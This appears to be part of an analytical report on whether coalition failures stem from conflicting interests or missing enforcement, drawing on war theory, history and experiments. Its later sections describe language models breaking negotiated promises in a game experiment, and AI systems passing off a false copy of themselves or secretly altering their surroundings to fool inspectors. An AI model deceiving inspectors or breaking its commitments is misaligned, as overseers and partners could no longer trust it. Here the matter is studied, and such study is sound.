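Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a condition that certain strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. One farmer has several strains and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain gets yellow shanks, so he thinks the condition is genetic. Another farmer has only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds yellow corn and the rest white. Only the birds on yellow corn get yellow shanks, so she thinks diet causes it. Both farmers observed correctly, but every case in both flocks required both the susceptible genes and the yellow corn.

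The same thing can happen with coalitions. Suppose that a share t of the coalitions in a region contain a temptation, that a share n of them lack enforcement, and that these are independent of each other. A coalition fails only if it has a temptation and lacks enforcement, so the failure rate is tn. The total variance in whether coalitions fail is tn(1 − tn), and statisticians would divide it into three parts:

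- differences in interests: n²t(1 − t)
- differences in enforcement: t²n(1 − n)
- the interaction between them: t(1 − t)n(1 − n)

In the hills, half the coalitions contain a temptation and 90 percent lack enforcement. On the coast, 90 percent contain a temptation and half lack enforcement.

| | Failure rate | Variance due to interests | Variance due to enforcement | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
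| **Hills** | 45% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| **Coast** | 45% | 9% | 82% | 9% |

Coalitions fail equally often in both regions, and every failure has the same two causes. But a scholar who studied only the hills would conclude that interests matter most, while one who studied only the coast would conclude that enforcement does. If nobody in the hills ever enforced a deal, n would be 1, and only differences in interests could explain why some coalitions there survived and others failed. Enforcement would be the only explanation on the coast if every coalition there faced the same temptation, making t equal to 1.

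Lewontin concludes that such an analysis describes only the population it comes from and can be a poor guide to what would happen if something changed. Krieger retells a parable by the biologist Lancelot Hogben about a city under a long siege, where a million children are stunted for lack of vitamins. Only four, whose father is a biochemist with a private supply, grow normally. A committee of statisticians reports that diet explains far less than 1 percent of the variation in body weight, and concludes that ending the siege would make little difference to the children's weight. The committee's arithmetic is right, but its conclusion is wrong because the stunted children need vitamins to grow normally.

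The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended the use of variance to study genetic causes. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, thinks that he and Lewontin disagree partly because they have different concepts of genetic causation and different purposes. Purpose also matters when explaining why coalitions fail. An insurer in the hills who wants to predict which coalitions will fail next year should look at the partners' interests, since there is little enforcement there, but a ruler who wants fewer failures might do better to set up courts.

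No government stands above the great powers to enforce their treaties. The but-for test counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, so one could blame the lack of enforcement for every war that a perfectly binding treaty would have prevented. But the treaties that held had no enforcement either, so its absence cannot by itself explain why others failed. "Commitment problem" would then be the catch-all label that Powell warned against.

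Powell also extends the category of commitment problems to wars over things that cannot be divided, such as a holy site or a throne, which some scholars have treated as a separate type. He argues that because fighting is costly, there is always some agreement that both sides would prefer to war, but they cannot bind themselves to keep it.

His reasoning applies to some of the towns that each wanted to supply the general. Suppose a league is worth 3 to the town that leads it and −1 to the town that follows, and neither can compensate the other. Tossing a coin for the command would be worth 1 to each on average, so both would agree to it, but the loser would then do better to leave. A court that could hold the loser to the result would save the league, so this failure belongs with the 55, although it looks like one of the 25. If following is worth −5 instead, the coin toss is worth −1 on average,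 neither town would agree to it, and the failure stays with the 25. A historian therefore has to know in some detail how much each town minded following before deciding which group a failure belongs in.

### The case for dividing the blame anyway

People regularly single out causes and often agree about them. For example, nobody blames the oxygen for a house fire. The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré based their account of causation in the law on this habit. The philosopher Lipton explains that they hold the line between causes and "mere conditions" to be often a matter of fact, not of legal policy. In their view, we usually pick out as the cause something abnormal or a person's deliberate act. If they are right, a historian could look for the abnormal condition in each of the 55 failures and count how often it was the temptation and how often it was the lack of enforcement.

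Blaming whichever condition is abnormal might work well within one setting. If business partners in a city with good courts fall out while a flood has closed the courts, the abnormal condition is the lack of enforcement. If two states fall out after one of them discovers oil, the abnormal condition is the new temptation, because states never had a court to begin with. But what counts as abnormal depends on the comparison, as Hart and Honoré themselves noticed. A peasant may say that a drought caused a famine, while an international food agency blames the government for not storing grain.

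The causal field is Mackie's term for the set of cases we have in mind when we ask what caused something. A man's exposure to radiation may explain why he developed skin cancer now and not earlier in his life, but it cannot explain why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. A historian who compares a broken alliance with the same alliance ten years earlier will probably find that the temptation to defect is new. One who compares it with a business partnership under similar strain will notice that the alliance had no court to enforce its terms. Both differences are real, but a count of such findings would partly reflect which comparisons the historian happened to make.

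If we instead look for a deliberate act, we would blame the traitor every time, because every betrayal is deliberate. That is a good answer to a moral question. Hume's early farmer, who accepts his neighbour's help and then refuses to return it, could hardly excuse himself by saying that half the fault lay with an absent magistrate. But if the late farmer foresees the betrayal and never helps, there is no traitor to blame.

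A more practical defence is that we should call something the cause if we can change it. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disorder that can cause intellectual disability, but a suitable diet prevents the harm. The harm requires both the gene and an ordinary diet. Doctors reasonably concentrate on the diet because they can change it. In the same way, a reformer who can set up courts but can't alter what people want has good reason to concentrate on enforcement.

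This is a sound way to choose what to do, but it doesn't divide the blame in general, because different people can change different things. A king can set up a court, whereas a merchant may only be able to choose partners who want what he wants. An attributable share also doesn't show either of them how much they could achieve. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* notes that, for illness, such shares ignore technical, economic or ethical obstacles to removing the cause. Suppose real courts could have prevented only 30 of the 55 failures that perfect enforcement would have prevented, while an agreement to pool profits could have prevented 20 of the 80 that aligned interests would have prevented. Courts would then have prevented more failures, even though conflicting interests contributed to more of them.

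The last defence is a mathematical method that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group produces among its members. Each member's share is the amount that member adds on joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The method always gives an answer, and the shares always add up to what the group produces.

To apply it to the record, treat enforcement and aligned interests as the two members and the failures they prevent as the product.

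| Order | Prevented by enforcement | Prevented by aligned interests |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement first | 55 | 25 |
| Aligned interests first | 0 | 80 |
| **Average** | **27.5** | **52.5** |

The averages add up to 80, so we could say that the lack of enforcement was responsible for about 34 percent of the preventable failures and conflicting interests for about 66 percent. The method counts nothing twice and treats both causes equally.

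But the equal treatment comes from the method, which gives each cause half of any failure that needed both, whatever the record shows about the case. The shares also depend on how we list the causes. Suppose that in each of the 55 cases either a court or the prospect of future dealings would have kept the partners honest. If we list the lack of a court and the lack of a future separately, each of the 55 failures has three causes, and each cause gets a third. The two kinds of missing enforcement together get two-thirds of 55, or about 36.7, and conflicting interests get 18.3 plus the other 25, or about 43.3. This change in the list raises the share due to missing enforcement from 34 to 46 percent.

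Neither version predicts how many failures a reform would prevent. Enforcement would have prevented 55, not 27.5 or 36.7. A Shapley split is more useful for dividing a bill or a prize. If a court and a peace society had together prevented 80 failures and had to divide a reward, they might well accept 27.5 and 52.5 as fair shares. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* makes a similar point about a ranking of American counties that gives 40 percent of the weight to social and economic factors, 30 percent to behaviour, 20 percent to medical care and 10 percent to the physical environment. Such weights are acceptable if everyone understands that they express value judgements, but they do not describe what causes good health.

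### Changing one factor at a time

Krieger recommends estimating the effect of a particular change. Her example is a study that found a minimum wage of $15 an hour could have prevented between 2,800 and 5,500 premature deaths in New York City. The researchers did not have to decide what percentage of each death was due to low pay.

We can do the same with the 100 failures, as long as we say what happens to the other factor.

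| Change | Other factor | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Add enforcement | Interests stay as they were | 55 |
| Add enforcement | Interests are already aligned | 0 |
| Align interests | There is still no enforcement | 80 |
| Align interests | Enforcement is already in place | 25 |

Each of these numbers has a clear meaning, and they do not need to add up to 100. Saying that the other factor stays constant is not enough, because enforcement prevents 55 failures or none depending on the level at which we hold the partners' interests. Lewontin asks geneticists for the same kind of information, a table of how an organism turns out under each combination of genes and environment, which they call a norm of reaction.

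The size of the change matters too. In the table, "aligned interests" means that the partners no longer have any conflict that could break the deal, a very large change, and "enforcement" means a court that never fails. Smaller changes can be enough, or can achieve nothing. The penalty of 0.67 that just saves the repeated coalition would make no difference if the members' interests were 30 percent less opposed, because they would cooperate anyway. A penalty of 0.3 would be too small to save the original coalition.

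The table also assumes that people would have attempted the same 100 coalitions with or without reliable courts. But people who can rely on a court may sign agreements with partners they would otherwise have avoided, and some of those agreements would fail for new reasons. The figure of 55 is a fair estimate for the coalitions in the record, but if a country set up courts, its total number of failures might fall by less, or even rise.

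To estimate any line of the table from history, a historian would need to compare coalitions that differed in one factor and were alike in the other. None of the 55 coalitions that broke under temptation had any enforcement, so the historian would also need to find coalitions that faced the same temptation but had a court to enforce their agreements. Many of those will have survived, so a list of failures would leave them out.

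## Can records or experiments tell the two causes apart?

Before comparing coalitions that failed with coalitions that survived, a historian must decide what kind of failure each set of treaties, letters and minutes describes. Scholars of war have worked on this problem for decades, because war raises much the same puzzle of why two sides miss an agreement that both would have preferred.

### Three ways to miss a deal

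Fearon uses a simple example to show why war between rational states is puzzling. Two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon looks for reasons why rational leaders of states in this position might still fight.

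Private information is one reason two sides may fight instead of settling. If each side is sure of winning, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Sharing what they know could prevent this, but each has a motive to exaggerate its strength or to hide plans that depend on secrecy. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had good intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims of strength, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

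Another reason is the commitment problem. Fearon also considers a third reason, that some things, such as a throne, cannot be divided, but he finds it less convincing.

Conflict of interest is missing from this list because all three explanations assume that each side wants more of whatever is in dispute. Fearon argues, against the common view, that rational states always have some agreement available that both would prefer to war, at least if they can divide the stakes. Anyone who sorts failures by his scheme will therefore never find one caused by conflicting interests alone.

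The causes can also combine. If striking first brings a large enough advantage, a split of the $100 will hold only if each person gets at least $48. If one of them then misjudges by $5 what the other will accept, they may fight. The same mistake would probably do no harm if any split between $30 and $70 would hold. Fearon suggests that something like this happened in 1914, when leaders saw large advantages in striking first and relatively few hostile signals were enough to commit both sides to war.

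### Drawing lots for a holy city

Powell's claim that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems depends on comparing war with a lottery. Two states want a holy city that neither will share. The first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the city's value. They could instead draw lots with the same odds.

| | First state | Second state |
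|---|---|---|
| War | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Drawing lots | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both states would prefer to draw lots, but the loser would have nothing and could still go to war for an expected payoff of 0.48 or 0.32. Each knows this about the other, so the draw would not settle the dispute. Powell compares it to arbitration between two firms, which saves them the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

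Fearon had already doubted that many disputes are truly indivisible. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the quarrel over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, the rival candidates could in principle have taken turns as king, but this would have broken so many conventions that it was politically unworkable. Fearon therefore expects domestic politics to be the main explanation for such wars, while Powell attributes them to the lack of anyone to enforce the result. The same historical evidence can thus be used to place a war over who should be king in either category.

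The Soviet war with Finland in 1939 is similarly hard to classify. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad, and the Finns refused to give them up. The dispute was over territory, but one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they did not trust Stalin to stop there, since he could use the islands to press them for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise restraint may have helped cause the war, and adds that private information also made the negotiations harder.

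### Britain and Germany in 1939

In the usual models of private information, states that knew everything about each other would never fight. Powell points out the strange implication that a state content with the present borders would always rather buy off a dissatisfied rival than fight, however much the rival wanted. It could offer the rival exactly what the rival expected to gain from war and keep whatever the war would have destroyed.

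These models imply that Britain went to war in 1939 because it did not know how much Hitler wanted and so offered him too little. Powell thinks this gets the history wrong. British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s and made larger and larger concessions. They became more certain of his aims after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, and this made war more likely. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east.

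Hitler may still have misjudged Britain. On 25 August he ordered an attack on Poland for the next day, but he cancelled the order within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. On 31 August, the day before the actual attack, he still expected Britain and France to stay out.

The historian Gerhard Weinberg thinks Hitler would have attacked even if he had been certain that Britain would fight, but Powell finds that the evidence from before the summer of 1940 is also consistent with the opposite view. Powell doubts that Hitler would have put pressure on Poland in the spring of 1939 if he had known Britain would fight. He is more confident that Britain and Germany would have fought eventually, because Hitler attacked Britain in 1940, after it had made clear that it would not give way. Powell acknowledges that this is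 "a judgment about a counterfactual".

If Powell is right, 1939 comes close to what he calls a pure commitment problem, in which states know everything relevant about each other and still fight. But most people would describe the same facts as a conflict of interest, because Hitler would not have accepted even the most that Britain would concede. Both descriptions are compatible with Powell's theory, because a lottery with the same odds as the war would still have been better for both sides.

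Nobody in London or Berlin was considering drawing lots for eastern Europe, and it is hard to imagine a document that would show whether they would have agreed to it if a higher power had guaranteed the result. So although the records of 1939 can help a historian decide how much private information mattered, they are much less useful for separating a commitment problem from a conflict of interest.

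### Italy changes sides

Italy's change of sides in the First World War is closer to this report's subject, because it broke up an existing coalition. From 1882 Italy belonged to the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, which the three renewed in December 1912. The treaty required Italy to fight if two or more great powers attacked an ally that had not provoked them. It also required Austria-Hungary and Italy to agree on compensation before either occupied territory in the Balkans.

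In July 1914 Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum without first reaching such an agreement with Italy. When a general war followed, Italy declared itself neutral, arguing that its allies had not been attacked without provocation. Over the following months its government negotiated with both sides. It wanted the Italian-speaking lands under Austrian rule, above all the Trentino and Trieste.

Austria-Hungary at first refused to give up any of its land. In March 1915, under pressure from Germany, it offered part of the Trentino, to be handed over after the war. In April, Italy asked for much more and wanted possession at once. On 26 April it signed the secret Treaty of London with Britain, France and Russia. They promised it the Trentino, South Tyrol, Trieste, Istria and part of Dalmatia if it entered the war within a month. Italy renounced the Triple Alliance in early May. Austria-Hungary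 then improved its offer, with Germany as guarantor, but Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary on 23 May.

Conflicting interests can explain all this. Italy wanted land that Austria-Hungary wanted to keep, and the two were rivals in the Balkans and the Adriatic. Austria-Hungary, with its many nationalities, also had reason to fear that other neighbours would make similar claims if it gave in to Italy. The Entente could be more generous because most of the land it promised belonged to its enemy. In October 1914 the Italian prime minister, Antonio Salandra, had spoken of *sacro egoismo*, or "sacred egoism", as the guide to policy. On this reading, Italy changed sides because the Entente offered more of what it wanted.

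One can also explain it as a commitment problem. Both governments might have preferred trading land for neutrality to fighting a war in the Alps, where hundreds of thousands of soldiers later died. But if Austria-Hungary won the wider war, it could refuse to hand over the land, and Italy could no longer threaten to join its enemies. This would explain why Italy wanted the land immediately. Austria-Hungary worried that Italy might take the land and then demand more, or attack anyway from a better position. Like the two lords, each government would have had to trust a partner whose bargaining position was about to improve. Germany tried to provide the missing enforcement with its guarantee.

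The two readings differ about what the governments would have done if somebody could have held them to a deal. Suppose a historian found a private note in which Sidney Sonnino, the Italian foreign minister, said he would accept the March offer if Austria-Hungary handed over the land at once. That would favour the commitment reading. A note refusing any offer without Trieste would favour the conflict reading. We would also need to know whether Austrian ministers would have given up more if they had been certain Italy would stay neutral.

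The evidence we have is ambiguous. The large gap between the Austrian offer in March and the Italian demands in April suggests a conflict that no guarantee could have resolved, but governments often ask for more than they expect to get. Italy's insistence on immediate possession suggests that it distrusted Austria, but a government that already preferred the Entente might have made the same demand because it expected Austria to refuse. Italy's rejection of the better Austrian offer in May shows little about what it would have accepted in March, because by May it had promised the Entente to fight.

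Italians also disagreed about what they wanted. Giovanni Giolitti, a former prime minister with many supporters in parliament, argued in early 1915 that Italy could gain quite a lot without going to war. If he had been in office, Italy might have accepted an Austrian offer that Salandra's government rejected.

It also matters which promise we imagine a court enforcing. A court that could enforce the treaty of 1912 would have made Austria-Hungary settle compensation with Italy before occupying Serbian land, and would have stopped Italy from attacking its ally. A court that could enforce only a new trade of land for neutrality would have helped only if there were terms both governments would accept, and by April 1915 there may have been none. So a historian could correctly say that enforcing the treaty would have prevented the betrayal and also that guaranteeing the Austrian offer would not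 have been enough.

### What documents leave out

Treaties and diplomatic papers are good sources for terms, dates and stated reasons. The clause on Balkan compensation, for example, shows that Italy and Austria-Hungary foresaw a conflict there. The dates show that Italy had already signed with the Entente when Austria-Hungary made its best offer. But stated reasons may not reveal motives. Italy had a good legal argument for neutrality in August 1914, and it had every reason to use it whatever its motive was.

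Fearon reasons that if leaders often went to war because they lacked information about each other's armies, they should sometimes have inferred from an opponent's refusal to back down that it was stronger than they had thought. Diplomatic records should then contain remarks to that effect. Fearon knows of no clear case in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of how willing an opponent is to fight. He therefore suspects that private information about military strength may matter less than mistakes that better reasoning could have avoided.

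Records are least helpful about offers that nobody made. A 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, is a partial exception. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely would "drive us to war" or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether it had a duty to start a war at the best moment.

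Powell uses Eisenhower's letter to illustrate another kind of commitment problem. If two states spend 30 percent of their combined income each year on deterring each other, and a war would permanently destroy 20 percent of it, at least one would do better by attacking, as long as both care enough about the future. Both would gain by disarming together if each could trust the other to disarm. The letter shows Eisenhower considering the cost of deterrence, but not what he would have done if a treaty could have bound the Soviet Union to disarm.

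Even a complete record of what both sides wanted and believed might not explain a particular failure. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that a sufficient explanation must leave the onset of war partly to chance. On this view, explaining a single war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon himself uses history mainly as evidence that his mechanisms are plausible, which is a more modest purpose than explaining particular wars.

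### Experiments with shifting power

Experimenters can create situations that history did not provide. In Tingley's (2011) *The Dark Side of the Future*, pairs of students divided a prize worth 1 in each round. One student proposed a division, and the other could accept or reject it. After a rejection, each paid 0.2 and a computer drew lots for the whole prize, which the winner then kept in every later round. The proposer had a 30 percent chance of winning this lottery in the first round and 70 percent from the second round on.

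Tingley kept this shift in power the same for everyone and varied the chance that the game would continue after each round. The figures below, derived from his model, show the choice facing the student whose power was about to decline.

| | 30% chance of another round | 70% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of fighting at once | 0.80 | 2.13 |
| Most that peace could offer | 1.07 | 1.56 |

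The second row assumes that the other student gives away the whole prize in the first round and then uses his greater power in every later one. A generous first offer can keep the peace if the game is likely to be short, but no first offer is large enough if it is likely to be long.

Each version had 36 students, who played against a series of partners. The first time through, students rejected almost the same share of first-round offers in both versions. The second time, they rejected 51 percent of first-round offers when the game was likely to be short and 63 percent when it was likely to be long, a difference that could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.08). The difference was much clearer for generous offers of at least 0.7, which they rejected 35 percent of the time in the short version and 61 percent in the long one.

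Members of the repeated coalition described earlier became more loyal when they cared more about the future, but in Tingley's game the prospect of a long future makes an agreement harder to keep. A traitor in the repeated coalition can expect to lose later because of the betrayal, while the student in the declining position can expect to lose later because of having kept the peace. A historian therefore cannot assume that partners who expected a long relationship had strong enforcement, because that depends on what they expected to happen during it.

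The model predicted that students in the short version would offer 0.73 and that nobody would reject it. But the average offer was 0.63 the second time through, and students rejected about half of all offers. They may have disliked unequal offers, misunderstood the game or still been learning how to play. Whatever the reason, many rejections had little to do with the commitment problem that Tingley was studying.

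Tingley's experiment also had no version in which students could make binding promises. In the long game, the prizes are worth about 3.33 in total. Fighting is worth 2.13 to the declining student and 0.80 to the other, so both would do better under a binding deal that gave them 2.30 and 1.03. If students had accepted such deals when a computer enforced them and rejected the same terms when it did not, that would have been good evidence that enforcement made the difference.

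*Rationalist Experiments on War* (Quek 2017) used laboratory experiments to separate the commitment problem from private information. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, private information made no significant difference. Historians cannot make this comparison for 1939 because they cannot rerun that summer with Hitler fully informed about British intentions.

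Quek also studied how Japan's leaders made decisions just before the Pacific War, so that the historical study and the experiments could offset each other's weaknesses. An earlier dissertation, *Rationalist causes of war*, paired experiments with the decision records of three wars. An experiment can show that a mechanism causes conflict among students, and the records can show whether leaders with far more at stake reasoned similarly.

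It is harder to separate the two parts of the commitment problem itself, the temptation to break an agreement and the lack of enforcement. Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, randomly assigned people to conditions that produce a commitment problem and studied how they bargained. Comparing people who face the whole problem with people who don't can show how much harm it does, but measuring what each part contributes requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

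### Contracts between AI players

An experiment with AI systems comes closer to telling the two causes apart. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had six language models play a board game called CT-Bench. Two players start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. To move onto a red or blue square, a player must give up a chip of that colour, but one player has only red chips and the other only blue, apart from two green chips each for the neutral corner squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player that doesn't reach it gets nothing.

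The players can promise to pay for each other's later moves. A player who breaks such a promise keeps a chip worth 5 points, but may leave the other player stranded with a score of zero instead of as much as 70. Each model is instructed to care only about its own score.

Wyse and colleagues used 80 boards. On 20 of them, both players could reach the goal alone. On another 20, each needed two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, one player could finish alone but the other needed help. Before the first move, the players could negotiate one of three kinds of contract, depending on the version of the game:

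- **A coded contract** listed the squares that each would pay for, and a program transferred the chips automatically.
- **A natural-language contract** covered the same sort of promise, but another AI model read the negotiation and decided which moves it covered.
- **A points contract** let each player promise the other up to 20 of the points it would earn by finishing.

On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with a coded contract, and 46 percent with a natural-language contract.

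Poor enforcement does not explain the fall. The AI judge enforced the natural-language contracts too, and it made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed 4 chips from each other in all, so they still had to make further deals. They made only about half as many of these deals with natural-language contracts as with coded ones. They also cited the contract as a reason for 94 percent of the trades they refused, compared with 74 percent with coded contracts. Wyse and colleagues think the models relied too heavily on their existing contracts. Many of these failures therefore look more like miscoordination than like a commitment problem.

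On the unequal boards, the coded contract raised the weaker player's average reward by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. The stronger player could score 70 without any help, so it had little need for its partner's promises. It could have asked for something in return for its chips, but the models often agreed to cover an equal number of squares instead. The effect of the same kind of contract therefore depended on what the players needed from each other. We would expect this interaction if a failure requires both causes.

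A smaller set of games shows the interaction more clearly. Wyse and colleagues paired the model GPT-4.1 with two different partners on the 20 boards where each player needed the other. Without a contract, Haiku 4.5 kept all 81 promises that came due, while Qwen-3-30B kept 6 of 133. The table adds the two players' average scores, for a maximum possible total of 140.

| First player and second player | No contract | Coded contract |
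|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 130.0 | 120.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 133.5 | 119.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 8.0 | 101.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 113.7 |

When the partner broke nearly all its promises, the contract raised the total score by 59 points in one order of play and 93 in the other, but when the partner kept its promises anyway, the total was slightly lower with the contract. The low scores can't be divided into a share caused by Qwen-3-30B's behaviour and a share caused by the lack of a contract, because changing either one removed most of the shortfall.

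But the two partners may differ in ability as well as in what they want. Qwen-3-30B is a weaker model, and it also refused trades that would have helped it. Both partners were told to be selfish and could earn the same points, yet one kept its word and the other did not. So an experimenter who sets the payoffs does not necessarily set the players' interests. The scores do not fully describe what the models were trying to do, just as money does not seem to explain all the rejected offers in Tingley's experiment.

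The points contract changes interests more directly. A player that will receive 10 points if its partner finishes has no reason to withhold a chip worth 5 that the partner needs. These contracts helped only a little, raising the share of games in which both players finished from 60 to 62 percent across all the boards, while coded contracts raised it to 79 percent. When one player controlled the last squares before the goal, it broke 21 percent of its promises there with a points contract, compared with 30 percent without one.

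This does not show that enforcement matters more than interests. On 39 percent of the unequal boards, only one player stood to receive points from the other's success, so the contract gave the second player no new reason to help. A points contract is also a binding promise that uses enforcement to change what the players want to do, so the experiment compares two uses of enforcement.

The experiment has other limits. In the main results, each model played against a copy of itself, and every model except GPT-4.1 played each board only once with each kind of contract. GPT-4.1 played each board five times, and the contracts kept the same ranking, although its results with natural-language contracts shifted by about 10 percentage points. The players met only once, so they could not build reputations, and there were only two of them, so they could not form a coalition against a third. The six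 models are no longer among the strongest available, and newer ones might negotiate better contracts or find better ways around them.

None of these experiments tests the shared-payoff argument, since none compares players who share a single score with and without a binding contract.

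## Do the mechanisms proposed for AIs change what they can promise or what they want?

The coded contracts in CT-Bench relied on a program outside the players to move the chips. Other proposals would let AI systems bind themselves, for which they might open their code to inspection, write programs that cooperate only with certain other programs, merge into one system, or edit their own goals. Such a mechanism could save a coalition by changing enforcement, what the partners know about each other, or what they want. Merging and goal editing change enforcement and interests at the same time.

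### Reading a partner's code

Hume's late farmer has to guess whether his neighbour will repay him, but an AI system might be able to check whether its counterpart will. Clifton suggests in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that highly capable AI systems could copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until satisfied.

This would change only what the partners know. Suppose one early farmer in ten would return a favour out of honesty. A late farmer who helps ends up with 8 if his neighbour returns the favour and −2 if not, so he should help only if the chance of return is above 20 percent. At 10 percent he helps nobody, and the honest farmers lose their harvests along with the rest. If he could read his neighbours' minds, he would help only the honest ones, since the others would be as tempted as before not to return the favour.

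An inspector could also test how an ally will behave later. If the two lords were AI systems, the declining one could run a copy of its ally in a simulated second year, with the army already raised, and see the copy break the pact. The declining lord would then know what its ally will want later, but that knowledge would not save the pact.

Sometimes a party does better if others can't read it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI system defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if it is unsure. If the defender can lie, the attacker can't rely on what it says and always raids the fields. If everyone knows that the defender cannot lie, it will announce when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. Suppose the defender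 loses 1 in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. The honest defender then loses 5 on average, while the one that can lie loses 1. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a similar danger in a more general model, where a party that can show hard evidence may end up worse off than if it couldn't.

A system that gains from seeming honest has a reason to hand over a false copy of itself. Mathematical models of programs that read each other usually assume that the code they read is the code that will run. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a survey of ways in which AI systems might bind themselves, points out that even a genuine copy may mislead, because the system could have secretly changed its surroundings before the inspection. Large neural networks are also hard to interpret. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons have all been mapped, researchers still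 cannot explain most of what it does.

The survey considers two replies. Several AI systems could jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, and watch each other to make sure that nobody biased it. Or they could rely on chains of trust. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, B can vouch for each to the other. Both replies have drawbacks, and nobody knows how much more capable an arbitrator would have to be. An arbitrator that checks intentions would still change only what the systems know about each other, unless it also punished traitors as a court does.

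### Programs that cooperate conditionally

Transparency is more powerful when a system can act on what it reads. Suppose two AI systems play a prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs of the repeated coalition. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, describe a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other's program before it acts. If both submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else makes the opponent's program defect, and gets at most 1.

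This is a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other party is verifiably bound to do its part. It works as enforcement, since both players still prefer 5 to 3 but no program can get 5 from this opponent.

Conditional promises are easy to get wrong. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise an item for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other's move, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting, so the promises leave open which they will do. The paper avoids both problems by making each player's commitment depend on the other's commitment instead of on the other's move.

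Their example is a divorce. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer or no lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. If the payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, a spouse never does worse by choosing a flexible lawyer, and two spouses who both choose one will cooperate.

By the theorem, for any game between two players, some set of devices like these can sustain every outcome that gives each player at least what he could get if the other were trying to keep his payoff as low as possible, including outcomes that depend on a lottery. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or give way. If only one fights, he gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give way, they get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would be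 worth 5 to each, but the loser would then do better to fight, which is the same difficulty as in the dispute over the holy city.

In Kalai and colleagues' proposed solution, each player's device specifies a lottery and contains a random number between 0 and 1. If both devices specify the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part and use the remainder to choose the outcome. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3, and any result below 0.5 might mean the first player gives way. As long as one player picks a number at random, the other cannot influence the result. The loser cannot fight afterwards because the loser's device makes the move. If the devices specify different lotteries, both players fight.

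The devices can sustain many outcomes, so the players still have to settle on one. Two tough lawyers are also a stable pair, because neither spouse gains by switching alone. Kalai and colleagues compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office with a huge stock of contracts, none of which takes effect unless both sign the same one. They expect that talking beforehand would usually be enough for the players to agree on one. But the buyer will still want a low price and the seller a high one.

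DiGiovanni and Clifton extend the theorem to players with secrets. In an example they adapt from the study of war, a country could prove its military strength to a rival by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the rival could attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disputed territory is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1. The country has a 70 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 30 percent chance if it is weak. The rival thinks the country is probably weak and offers it only 0.2. The country accepts if it is weak, but if it is strong it fights, which is worth 0.6 to it and 0.2 to the rival. A strong country prefers war to inspection if an attack on its weak point would cost it 0.3.

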